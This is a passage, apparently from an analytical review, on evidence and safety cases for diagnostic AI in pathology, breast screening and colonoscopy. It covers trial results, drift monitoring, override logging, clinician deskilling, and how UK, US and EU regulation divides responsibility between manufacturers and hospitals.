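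| Claim in the safety argument | What Articulate Pro adds |
|---|---|
| G5: controls on the model's missed cancers are sufficient | The detector missed 17 of 798 diseased cases in phases 3 and 4, two of them cancer, by a reference that the AI had influenced |
| G6: results reach the right patient | No count of mismatches in the main paper |
| G7: controls on false alarms are sufficient | In phase 3, the detector flagged 22 of 65 benign cases |
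| G8: controls on a wrong focus, map or grade are sufficient | The AI's grade was more than one group away from the pathologist's in 26 of 281 cancers |
| G9: controls on processing failures are sufficient | The study excluded 14 of 1,660 cases because of problems with the AI platform, but did not record downtime systematically |

False alarms occurred in about a third of benign cases, which is further evidence against the hospital's "low" rating for their probability. The pathologists did not accept these 22 flags as disease, which supports the pathologists' value as a control. But the study would have counted any false flag they accepted as a true one, so it cannot show how often pathologists reject false flags.

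The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* claims more in its title than the study supports. Browning and colleagues make their own claim conditional on training, monitoring and clinical audit. Their study shows that expert pathologists at three teaching hospitals could use the software without a visible change in the pattern of diagnoses. It did not measure harm to patients. Two of its authors worked for the manufacturer at the time, although the company took no part in the analysis.

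### MASAI: one reader or two

Breast screening has stronger evidence because researchers have randomly assigned women to AI or standard reading. Changes in staff, equipment and patients then affect both groups alike, which removes most of the doubts about a before-and-after comparison.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which took place at four screening sites in southwest Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination, as is usual. In the other group, software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which the software was calibrated to give to about a tenth of women.

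A radiologist therefore looked at every mammogram. The readers knew the risk score from the start, but for examinations with scores of 8 or more they first read the images without the software's marks and then with them. They were told to recall the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the alarm was obviously false. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, and any examination the software failed to process went back to standard reading. A hospital that copied the scoring but let a trainee do the single reading would be using a different system from the one in the trial.

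An early analysis of about 80,000 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group, with 44% fewer readings in the AI group. Lång and colleagues concluded that the procedure was safe, which in this analysis meant only that the trial could continue. They had set the lowest acceptable rate at 3 cancers per 1,000. The AI group's rate was about twice that, but a rate of 3.1 would also have passed, even though it is about 40% lower than the control group's.

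The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which appear after a normal screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years. They are a good test of the whole screening process because a missed cancer counts whether the software, the radiologist or the follow-up failed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for almost 106,000 women.

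| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, considering how much reading the AI would save, so the result met their standard for being no worse. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. Whether the reduced workload would justify that increase is not a statistical question, and a safety case that relies on the trial adopts the researchers' judgement that it would.

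The breast cancer screening trial recorded 82 missed cancers with AI support and 93 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result with the words "Fewer missed cancer cases". *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, correctly calls the reduction non-significant.

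The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant and came mostly from cancers found at screening. The published figures imply about 338 of these in the AI group and 262 in the control group. If all 76 extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, the AI group should have had roughly 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer. Most of the others would presumably have been found later, perhaps at the next screening, or never. Finding a cancer two years earlier can save a life, but treating one that would never have caused trouble does harm. The expert panel favours earlier detection as the explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up would give a firmer answer.

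### PRAIM: radiologists who chose when to use AI

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. In this study, called PRAIM, two radiologists read every examination independently, and a group of radiologists discussed it if either found it suspicious. Each radiologist could choose for each examination whether to use a viewer with the AI.

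The AI in PRAIM tagged more than half of all examinations as "normal". It rated a small group as highly suspicious, and if the radiologist judged one of these normal, it then showed an alert, which the makers call a safety net. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers had used the AI viewer. In 59% of that group only one reader had used it, so the study mostly tested pairs in which one reader worked without AI.

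The researchers estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), with a similar recall rate. The unadjusted rates were much closer, at 6.4 and 6.0. The AI classified 59% of examinations as normal in the AI group and 53% in the other group, so the two groups were not alike. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to examinations that were comparable in the AI's prediction and the pair of readers. When they tested the method on an imaginary intervention, they found almost no effect, as they should have. The correction is reasonable, but more than half of the estimated benefit depends on it, and a randomised trial would not need it.

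PRAIM found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of these extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never spread. Detection of invasive cancers rose by 7.8%, which could be due to chance. PRAIM therefore leaves more doubt than MASAI about how many women benefit from the extra detections.

The safety net alerted readers in 2,233 examinations. They accepted the alert in 1,077, and 204 of those examinations led to a cancer diagnosis. The second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. Readers rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up could show how many of those women had cancer.

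PRAIM's software analysed every examination but showed its result only in the AI viewer. The study therefore also allows a rare comparison between examinations tagged "normal" where a reader could see the tag and those where the tag was hidden.

| Per 10,000 examinations tagged "normal" | At least one reader used the AI viewer | Neither reader did |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed by a group | 519 | 509 |
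| Recalled | 123 | 108 |
| Biopsied | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Diagnosed with cancer | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Fewer cancers were found where the tag was visible, which could indicate automation bias. But readers who saw the tag sent just as many women on for discussion and recall, so it doesn't seem to have made them less suspicious. The difference arose later, when doctors decided on biopsies. The tag may have influenced those doctors, the women may have differed, or the difference may be due to chance, since the bottom row covers only 20 and 25 cancers. A randomised trial would be worthwhile, because a reassuring label could also affect care at the fourth handoff, after the radiologist has finished.

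Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 67 seconds on the rest. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the "normal" examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI and recalls 15% lower, but the study did not test this. Human readers found 20 cancers in the AI group's "normal" examinations, and a safety case for leaving such mammograms unread would have to justify missing them.

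### Other live studies

Some services add the AI to the two human readers instead of replacing one of them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* summarises ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even when both radiologists had cleared it. The two radiologists and the AI together did better than the two radiologists alone. This arrangement is the easiest to defend in a safety case because the AI's result cannot lead the first two readers to dismiss a cancer, but it saves them no work.

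Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) reported in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* that a similar extra-reader arrangement detected additional cancers. It was introduced first at one centre, then at several, and then in full live use. Several of the researchers worked at Kheiron, the company whose software needed new cut-offs in Grampian.

Outside breast screening, evidence from working clinics is uneven. *Augmentation or erosion?* identifies colonoscopy as the other image-based task with the strongest evidence, including randomised trials. During a colonoscopy, the software flags possible growths and the doctor has to decide at once whether to look closer. The third and fourth handoffs almost merge, since the person who sees the flag can also remove the growth. We can therefore infer little from the colonoscopy evidence about a biopsy report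 that has to pass through a laboratory system and a treatment meeting.

### From an average to one hospital

A randomised trial can support the claim that a way of working is, on average, no more than a stated margin worse than the usual one. It can also provide evidence of benefits to weigh against risks. Under the prostate team's risk table, for instance, a hospital may accept a moderate risk only if the benefits outweigh it, and results from live use are the best evidence of benefits. A trial alone cannot support the claim that a particular hospital has its own hazards under control.

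Suppose 20 hospitals take part in a trial and each has 100 patients with cancer. Without AI, every hospital detects the cancer in 75 of them. With AI, 19 hospitals detect it in 82, but the last detects it in only 40 because the software works poorly with its scanner. Average sensitivity rises from 75% to 79.9%, so the trial counts as a success, even though 35 more patients at the last hospital go home with an undetected cancer. Such a failure is plausible. In the silent run by Kelly and colleagues, the AI's recall rates were so high that the team had to change the cut-offs after two weeks.

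MASAI could not have revealed this kind of problem, because all its mammograms came from one manufacturer's machines and were read by 16 radiologists at a single site. Its leader, Kristina Lång, nevertheless told Lund University that there is "a rather low bar to get started", because a region in principle only has to connect the software to its existing systems. That may be fair for a region with the same machines and similar readers, but the experience in Grampian and London suggests that other regions should test the software on their own images first.

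The trial's result also comes from only one version of the software, Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared it with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%). In MASAI, women whose mammograms get the highest score have a second reader, so an update changes which women have only one. The change looks favourable on these figures, but nobody has shown that radiologists using version 2.1 would miss as few cancers as those in the trial.

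Rare failures are difficult to rule out because a study may include too few cases. Site A in Articulate Pro, which had connected the software directly to its laboratory system, reported 611 cases with AI. Even if someone had checked every case and found no result in the wrong patient's record, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 200 under the divide-by-three rule. At roughly 1,000 prostate biopsies a year, that could mean five patients. The test with slides of known identity would measure the error rate sooner than a larger clinical trial.

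A hospital can obtain some local evidence by starting with a second-read phase, as Articulate Pro did. Browning and colleagues suggest that this could help to decide how long the phase should last before pathologists move to concurrent reading. But collecting enough cases can take a long time. Site C handles about 400 prostate biopsies a year, and roughly three-quarters of its phase 4 cases were diseased, so it would need about a year to collect the 299 diseased cases that could support a miss rate below 1%. It had to give up the second-read phase after 11 cases.

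## Monitoring, incidents and clinicians' skills after adoption

A hospital's tests reflect the patients, machines, software and staff it had at the time, and all of these can change once the system is in routine use. Drift is a change in a system's performance over time because patients, equipment or practice have changed, and it can happen even if nobody alters the software. To keep a safety case valid, the hospital has to check whether its assumptions still hold and decide in advance which changes will require a new review of the argument.

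### Assumptions to watch

Jia and colleagues propose two kinds of monitoring for the prostate software. Automated checks would look for changes in the incoming images and in the model's performance. Clinical checks would compare the AI's outputs with the pathologists' final decisions and count how often each hazard occurs. Those counts could replace the team's earlier risk ratings, which were based on experience. A plan for that hospital might look like this.

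| Assumption in the safety case | What the hospital records | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|
| Patients resemble those in the tests | Age, reason for biopsy, share with cancer | A lasting shift in any of these |
| Scanners and laboratory methods are the same | Scanner model and software, staining method | Any planned change, before it takes effect |
| The AI is the version that the hospital tested | Version number | Any update, before it goes live |
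| The AI flags about as many cases as expected | Share of cases flagged each month | A count outside limits set in advance |
| Pathologists correct the AI's errors | Overrides of flags and of clean results, counted separately | A marked change in either |
| Results reach the right patient | Mismatches | A single case |

Jia and colleagues cite research in which the staining method affected a prostate model more than the make of scanner did. A laboratory manager who changes the stain may not know that this matters to the AI, so the laboratory's own procedure for approving changes has to include a warning.

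Even a change that removes a risk should prompt a review of the safety case. If the hospital adopts the software permanently, it may stop removing patients' identities from slides. That would eliminate one cause of mismatches, but the safety case would then describe a route that the data no longer follow.

Monitoring is expensive if a hospital has to build it separately for every product. Cardoso and colleagues counted nearly 700 AI medical products on the market in 2023. They proposed building monitoring into a shared platform that runs all of a hospital's imaging AI. The platform could track images and AI outputs, but it could count overrides only if the hospital also connected it to clinicians' reports.

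### An alarm-rate check

The number of alarms is the easiest thing to monitor, because nobody has to know which alarms are right. Take again the system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity that raises 140 alarms among 1,000 patients, 50 of them with the disease, and suppose that a clinic sees that many patients each month. The count will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of:

√(1,000 × 0.14 × 0.86) ≈ 11

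A common rule in quality control is to investigate any count more than three standard deviations from the expected count. Under this rule, the clinic would review the system if it had fewer than 107 or more than 173 alarms in a month. Chance alone would trigger a review about once in 30 years.

| What has changed | True alarms | False alarms | All alarms | Diseased patients without an alarm | Review? |
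|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 95 | 140 | 5 | No |
| Specificity falls to 84% | 45 | 152 | 197 | 5 | Yes |
| Twice as many patients have the disease | 90 | 90 | 180 | 10 | Yes |
| Sensitivity falls to 60% | 30 | 95 | 125 | 20 | No |
| Sensitivity falls to 60% and specificity to 88.4% | 30 | 110 | 140 | 20 | No |

The check works well when the AI starts to flag too many healthy people, as it did at the London screening sites. It also triggers a review when more sick people arrive but the AI's accuracy hasn't changed. It fails in the two most dangerous cases, where the AI misses 20 patients a month instead of five. Few patients have the disease, so losing a third of the true alarms hardly changes the total number of alarms.

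Following up the flagged patients helps a little. They have further tests within weeks, so if only the AI's sensitivity has fallen, the clinic soon learns that the share of correct flags has dropped from 32% to 24%. But the share would also drop to 24% if the AI had not changed and a third fewer patients had the disease. To tell which happened, the clinic needs to know what happened to the patients the AI did not flag.

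Suppose these patients go home, and those with the disease return with symptoms at times spread evenly over the next year. Normally, five return each month. Three months after sensitivity falls to 60%, the AI has missed 45 more patients than usual, but only about six of them have come back. The clinic has seen 21 returning patients where it expected 15, which could easily be chance. After six months, it has seen about 52 where it expected 30. That is a clear warning, but by then the AI has missed 90 extra patients. In breast screening the wait is longer, because interval cancers can take two years or more to appear.

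A clinic can get an answer sooner by examining some of the patients without an alarm. Cardoso and colleagues suggest that experts check a certain percentage of outputs. If each month the clinic fully examined 100 randomly chosen patients without an alarm, it would expect to find about two with the disease in three months at the old sensitivity, and about seven at the new one. If it started a review whenever it found five or more in that time, it would detect the fall in sensitivity about four times in five and hold a needless review about three times in 100. This would require 300 extra examinations, nearly all of healthy people.

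### What overrides reveal, and who records them

An override is a clinician's decision to depart from the AI's recommendation. The overall override rate is hard to interpret, because a fall could mean that the AI has improved or that clinicians have stopped checking it. It is more useful to count dismissed flags and overruled all-clears separately. If clinicians dismiss more flags, the AI is probably raising more false alarms, and if they find more disease in cases that the AI cleared, it is probably missing more.

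This second count could give an earlier warning than returning patients do. Suppose that clinicians in the example read every scan and find 39% of the disease that the AI misses, as the readers in the Nottingham experiment did. If the AI's sensitivity fell to 60%, their overrides of clean results would rise from about two a month to about eight. But if clinicians relied on the AI instead of searching the images themselves, the count would stay low and the monitoring would look reassuring even though the AI was missing more disease.

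Jia and colleagues recommend logging both the AI's output and the pathologist's diagnosis, and recording the reason when they differ. The log would be more informative if it also showed when the pathologist clicked the AI button, because agreement is better evidence of an independent check if the pathologist made the diagnosis before seeing the AI's output.

Published studies often leave out how often clinicians agree with the AI, override it or rely on it. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies that compared AI decision support with usual care or with older software. None reported any of these measures. Agreement and overrides are recognised measures, covered by DECIDE-AI, the reporting guideline for early clinical studies of AI that the reviewers used to sort the safety information. Only two studies had specified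 safety outcomes in advance. The safety information in the others was mostly about technical malfunctions or self-reported side effects.

The review covers primary care, where much decision support does not involve images, and its search ended in June 2025. Some of the systems may also have kept logs that the researchers did not publish. But without these figures, a reader cannot tell whether a good result came from accurate advice or from clinicians who corrected bad advice. A hospital therefore could not cite any of the 11 studies as evidence that its clinicians catch errors. Such reporting is possible, since PRAIM reported how many safety-net alerts radiologists accepted and rejected.

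### Who can switch the system off

A threshold protects patients only if someone acts when the system crosses it. On the platform that Cardoso and colleagues describe, a failed check would withhold the result from clinicians and alert the manufacturer. That response suits a single bad image, but when the alarm rate has drifted for a month, someone at the hospital has to decide whether to keep using the AI while people look for the cause.

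The safety case should name that person and a deputy. It would be sensible to let the head of the department stop the AI at once, without asking the managers who bought it, and to require a formal review before anyone turns it back on. A delay in stopping the AI can mean that disease is missed in more patients, which is worse than losing some time to an unnecessary stop.

The London team could raise its AI's cut-offs, but Jia and colleagues explain that hospitals can't adjust any cut-offs in the prostate software because the algorithm is fixed once the manufacturer releases a version. If a new stain doubled the false alarms, the hospital could go back to the old stain, warn the pathologists or stop using the software.

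Stopping also requires enough staff to do the work without AI. If a service had reduced its staff to match the 44% fewer readings in MASAI, going back to two readers for every mammogram would require almost 80% more readings. Unless the service had planned for this, its managers would be under great pressure to keep running a system they had doubts about.

### Incidents that nobody reports

Incident reports could show a hospital which faults others have already encountered. Naye and colleagues note that AI incident databases contain thousands of incidents and hazards from the past decade. That total combines medical imaging with other uses of AI, and calculating a rate would require knowing how often people used the systems. Naye and colleagues also say that how clinics identify and monitor such risks remains poorly described.

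A missed diagnosis is particularly unlikely to reach a database. The patient has to return, someone has to look up the AI's output for the earlier image, and that person has to file a report. If each of these three steps happens one time in three, the database receives one report for every 27 misses. A crash or a lost connection is obvious at once, so technical failures will probably make up too large a share of the reports.

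A clean recall history is weak evidence that a deployment is safe, because recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a product, concern faults in the product itself. In Grampian, the number of alarms jumped after an upgrade to the X-ray machines, although the AI was unchanged. If a hospital's own software put a result in the wrong record, that would not necessarily lead to a recall either.

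Research on prostate models gives a better idea of which faults to look for. In studies cited by Jia and colleagues, models missed some cancers that consisted of only a few glands or lay at the edge of the sample. They often raised false alarms on inflamed or shrunken tissue, and flaws from slide preparation caused errors at tissue borders. Jia and colleagues want a shared catalogue of such failures that hazard analysts and regulators can use as prompts. They also suggest nationwide surveillance. This would help because a fault that affects one slide in 10,000 may look like bad luck at each hospital, with the pattern visible only when hospitals pool their reports.

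### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

After a hospital adopts AI, clinicians may also lose ability because they leave part of a task to a machine, which is called deskilling. The best-known evidence is from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

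Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. The AI was on some days and off others, so the same doctors regularly worked with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

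| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points), or about a fifth, even after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If the AI caused the fall, trials that alternate between AI and standard examinations may exaggerate the benefit of AI. The AI seemed to add 2.9 points compared with the AI-off days, but detection with AI was still lower than before anyone used it.

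The fall in detection has other possible explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on the waiting list. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, so the researchers could not fully adjust for any change in the mix of patients. Busier doctors or a different mix of patients would also explain why detection was lower on the days with AI. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary ones. They also had no data on how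 long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

They dismiss the possibility that the doctors' skills changed for unrelated reasons, because such experienced people would be unlikely to change much in a few months. This argument also weakens their own interpretation, because doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience would be unlikely to lose their ability that quickly. If the AI had an effect, reduced attention on the days without it seems a better explanation than lost skill. Attention might recover faster than skill, but until it did, patients would be no safer than if the doctors had lost skill.

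van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also called *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, they argue, clinicians practise that part less and turn to others, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the skills that people need when the tool is absent or wrong. That is a reasonable distinction, but the Polish study did not measure whether the doctors had become better at anything else. In a reply published with the letter, the Polish team described its work as hypothesis-generating.

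### Later studies

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth in the bowel) of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
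|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced group while it was on. Neither group was significantly better or worse after its removal than before. For the experienced doctors, however, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end of that interval corresponds to a fall from 28% to about 23%, so a loss almost as large as the Polish one remains possible. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and two years of extra practice could have hidden a loss in this group.

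The two studies may also be compatible. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any effect on the Norwegians could have worn off. The studies also used different measures. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, so the loss may have been mostly in small growths, many of which the Norwegian measure would leave out.

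*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a third study, with 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. In examinations without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and those with low rates did not change significantly. This is evidence against a large general loss of skill, although Pedersen and colleagues note that ordinary learning over three years makes the result hard to interpret. *Augmentation or erosion?* counts only the Polish study as direct evidence on deskilling, but the other two also measured unaided work after exposure to AI. Together they make a rapid, lasting loss of skill look doubtful. They provide little evidence about pathologists or radiologists who use AI every day for ten years, or about trainees who have never worked without it.

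### If the clinicians could no longer manage alone

A safety case relies on clinicians' own skill to find disease that the AI misses and to take over when the AI is off. Suppose a clinician finds 85 of 100 diseased patients without AI. The software flags 90 of the same 100, and the clinician finds 39% of the other ten, or about four. Now suppose the clinician's ability to find disease without a flag falls by a fifth, roughly the drop seen in Poland.

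| | Found before the loss | Found after the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The ten patients that the AI misses | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| All 100 patients, with the AI off | 85 | 68 |

The loss of skill affects fewer than one patient in 100 while the AI is running, and the hospital would probably never notice it, but it affects 17 in 100 on a day without AI. The prostate safety case's rating of delayed output as negligible in severity would then no longer hold, and whoever has authority to switch off a faulty AI would have a much harder choice.

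Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI as separate indicators, and scheduling periods of work or simulation with the AI off. The Polish centres show that automatic AI-off days are feasible. But detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with 80% power takes about 820 examinations in each period, so this method could monitor a department but not a single doctor. For pathologists, a regular test on stored slides with known diagnoses would be quicker and would put no patient at risk. The hospital could set a pass mark and, if the department fell below it, reopen the claims about review and about working without AI.

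Jia and colleagues warn that there is no robust baseline for how well clinicians make decisions without AI. A hospital that wants one has to measure it before it introduces the software, because later tests cannot measure how well its staff performed before they used AI.

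## What regulators require and who answers for the decision

England, the United States and the European Union all require manufacturers to produce evidence about a diagnostic product, but none requires a hospital to measure how well its clinicians diagnose without AI before introducing the software. They differ in what they require the hospital to show and in how they treat the clinician's review.

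| | England | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer shows | That the product meets device law, plus a safety case under DCB0129 | That the product is safe and effective, or equivalent to one already on the market | That the product meets device law and, from August 2028, the AI Act |
| The hospital shows | A safety case for its own deployment, under DCB0160 | No safety case under federal law | From August 2028, competent overseers, monitoring and stored logs |
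| The clinician's review is | A risk control that the safety case has to justify | Part of the test for whether some software counts as a device | Something the manufacturer designs for and the hospital staffs |

### England: two safety cases for one product

NHS England divides the safety argument between two mandatory standards. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of health software, and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses it. The manufacturer and the user organisation must each appoint a clinical safety officer (a registered clinician with training in risk management), keep a hazard log and write a safety case report. The hospital can build on the manufacturer's report but cannot submit it as its own. For the prostate software, the work might be divided as follows.

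| Hazard | What the manufacturer can show | What only the hospital can show |
|---|---|---|
| The software misses a cancer | Its miss rate on test slides from supported scanners | That the hospital's own scanners and stains give similar results |
| A result enters the wrong patient's record | That the software returns the slide number it received | That the hospital's systems link this number to the right patient |
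| A pathologist accepts a wrong all-clear | How pathologists performed in experiments, and clear instructions for use | That its own pathologists have the time and training, and follow the reading arrangement |

The third hazard is the easiest for the manufacturer and the hospital to leave to each other. A manufacturer can list the pathologist's final decision as a control and leave it to hospitals to make it work. The hospital can then cite the manufacturer's instructions, which tell pathologists to make the final decision. Both hazard logs would look complete, although nobody had measured how many errors pathologists catch.

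Manufacturers have separate duties under device law. According to the UK government's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, they must make a product sufficiently safe for its intended population under normal conditions of use. This general duty covers bias and poor performance on new groups of patients. But manufacturers of products in Class I, the lowest risk class, declare their own compliance. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that many AI products are in this class, so their risks and benefits are poorly understood. A hospital that buys one has no outside assessment to build on, so its own safety case must supply more of the evidence that the product is safe.

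Many hospitals seem not to do that work. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) sent freedom of information requests to NHS organisations in England and found that only a minority of the digital products in use had full assurance under both standards. This kind of survey counts documents and can't show how good they are. In the review cited by Sujan and Habli, organisations struggled to define what their software did, which suggests that some of the existing documents are weak too.

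The 2018 editions of the two standards cover health software in general, from appointment systems to diagnostic AI, and NHS England is reviewing them. A revision could usefully require evidence about the human reviewer. The current editions require controls to be listed and assessed, but the author can still rate the risk from any hazard as low because a clinician is supposed to catch it.

### The National Commission's 44 recommendations

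The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, set up an expert commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. The government accepted all of them on 6 October, in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Acceptance does not by itself change the law, and a hospital's duties under DCB0160 have not changed.

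The first 23 recommendations concern regulation throughout a product's life, the next 11 responsibility across the health system, and the last 10 trust and transparency. Mondaq describes several that are directly relevant to a deployment safety case.

- Recommendation 18 asks for clear ways to report and share information about performance and safety.
- Recommendation 28 asks manufacturers and healthcare providers to set out in their contracts who delivers which risk controls.
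- Recommendation 30 asks health departments to define what a hospital needs before it is ready for AI.
- Recommendation 33 makes providers responsible for training their staff to use it.

The recommendation on contracts could close the gap between the two hazard logs. If the manufacturer's safety argument relies on a second read, the contract could specify this and whether the software enforces the order or the hospital has to check it. HTN quotes the commission's hope that frontline staff will not be "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". A contract helps only if the hospital has the staff and data to meet its obligations. If it simply made the hospital responsible for "appropriate clinical review", the burden would formally shift to the hospital but stay the same for the pathologist in practice.

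The commission wants monitoring to include more regular performance reports and a way for manufacturers to report when a product gets worse. It also wants to improve the Yellow Card scheme, through which people report problems with medicines and devices to the MHRA. Some clinicians who responded to the commission's consultation did not know that the scheme already covers AI devices. Better publicity should therefore bring in more reports, but it would do little to reveal missed diagnoses, which rarely lead to a report.

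The commission also proposes staged authorisation, which Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals that can show they are ready could use a product early, with extra risk controls, while the manufacturer collects evidence there for full authorisation. For software such as the retinal system, this could supply the evidence from live use that stored scans cannot. However, the hospitals that qualify will tend to have the best equipment and the most specialists, so their results would be weak evidence of how the product performs in a small hospital with an older scanner. That hospital should still run its own tests, even after full authorisation.

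Respondents to the consultation agreed strongly that AI should assist professionals and leave clinical decisions to them. Alongside the commission's report, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS, published guidance that stresses "appropriate human oversight", according to Mondaq. A safety case cannot use that phrase as evidence.

Much of the detail of UK regulation is still to come. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) reports that, by spring 2027, the MHRA will consult on which software counts as a device and in which class, and will publish a full timetable. A working group that includes the MHRA, NHS Resolution and the professional regulators will try to clarify who is responsible for what. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) explains that the Health Bill would also allow a licensing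 system under which the MHRA could assess devices itself instead of leaving this to private approved bodies, though later regulations would have to set the rules.

### The United States: when a recommendation is not a device

American law exempts some decision support from regulation as a medical device, and one of the reasons is that a clinician can check it. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software escapes if it meets four conditions:

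1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic instrument.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's notes or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

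The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in its guidance on clinical decision support. The 2022 version treated software that offers a single recommendation as a device. In the January 2026 revision, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce device rules for such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

Under the first condition, the retinal system and the prostate software are devices in American law because they analyze images, no matter how easily a clinician can inspect their output. A program that takes a radiologist's written findings and suggests the next step from a published guideline may well not be a device.

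A pipeline can do both, and the answer then depends on how its makers package it.

| Design | Likely status | What nobody may have tested |
|---|---|---|
| One product analyses the scan and recommends a referral | Device | Little, if the manufacturer tested the whole pipeline |
| A clinician writes the findings and software suggests the next step | Possibly exempt | The recommendations, since the FDA does not review them |
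| One company's model writes the findings and another company's software suggests the next step | The first is a device, the status of the second is open to argument | The two together |

The third design is the most troubling. The first company can show that its findings are accurate enough, and the second can show that its advice follows the guideline, but neither has to show what happens when a wrong finding passes from one system to the other. The hospital may be the only party that sees the two systems working together, and federal law does not require it to produce a safety case.

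The condition about independent review gives less protection in such a pipeline than it appears to. Suppose the screen reads "new vessels present, refer urgently" and links to the guideline. A clinician can confirm in seconds that this follows the guideline, but has to read the scan to confirm that the eye has new vessels. If the first model has missed the vessels, the recommendation will be "routine", the guideline will support it, and every step the clinician reviews will be correct.

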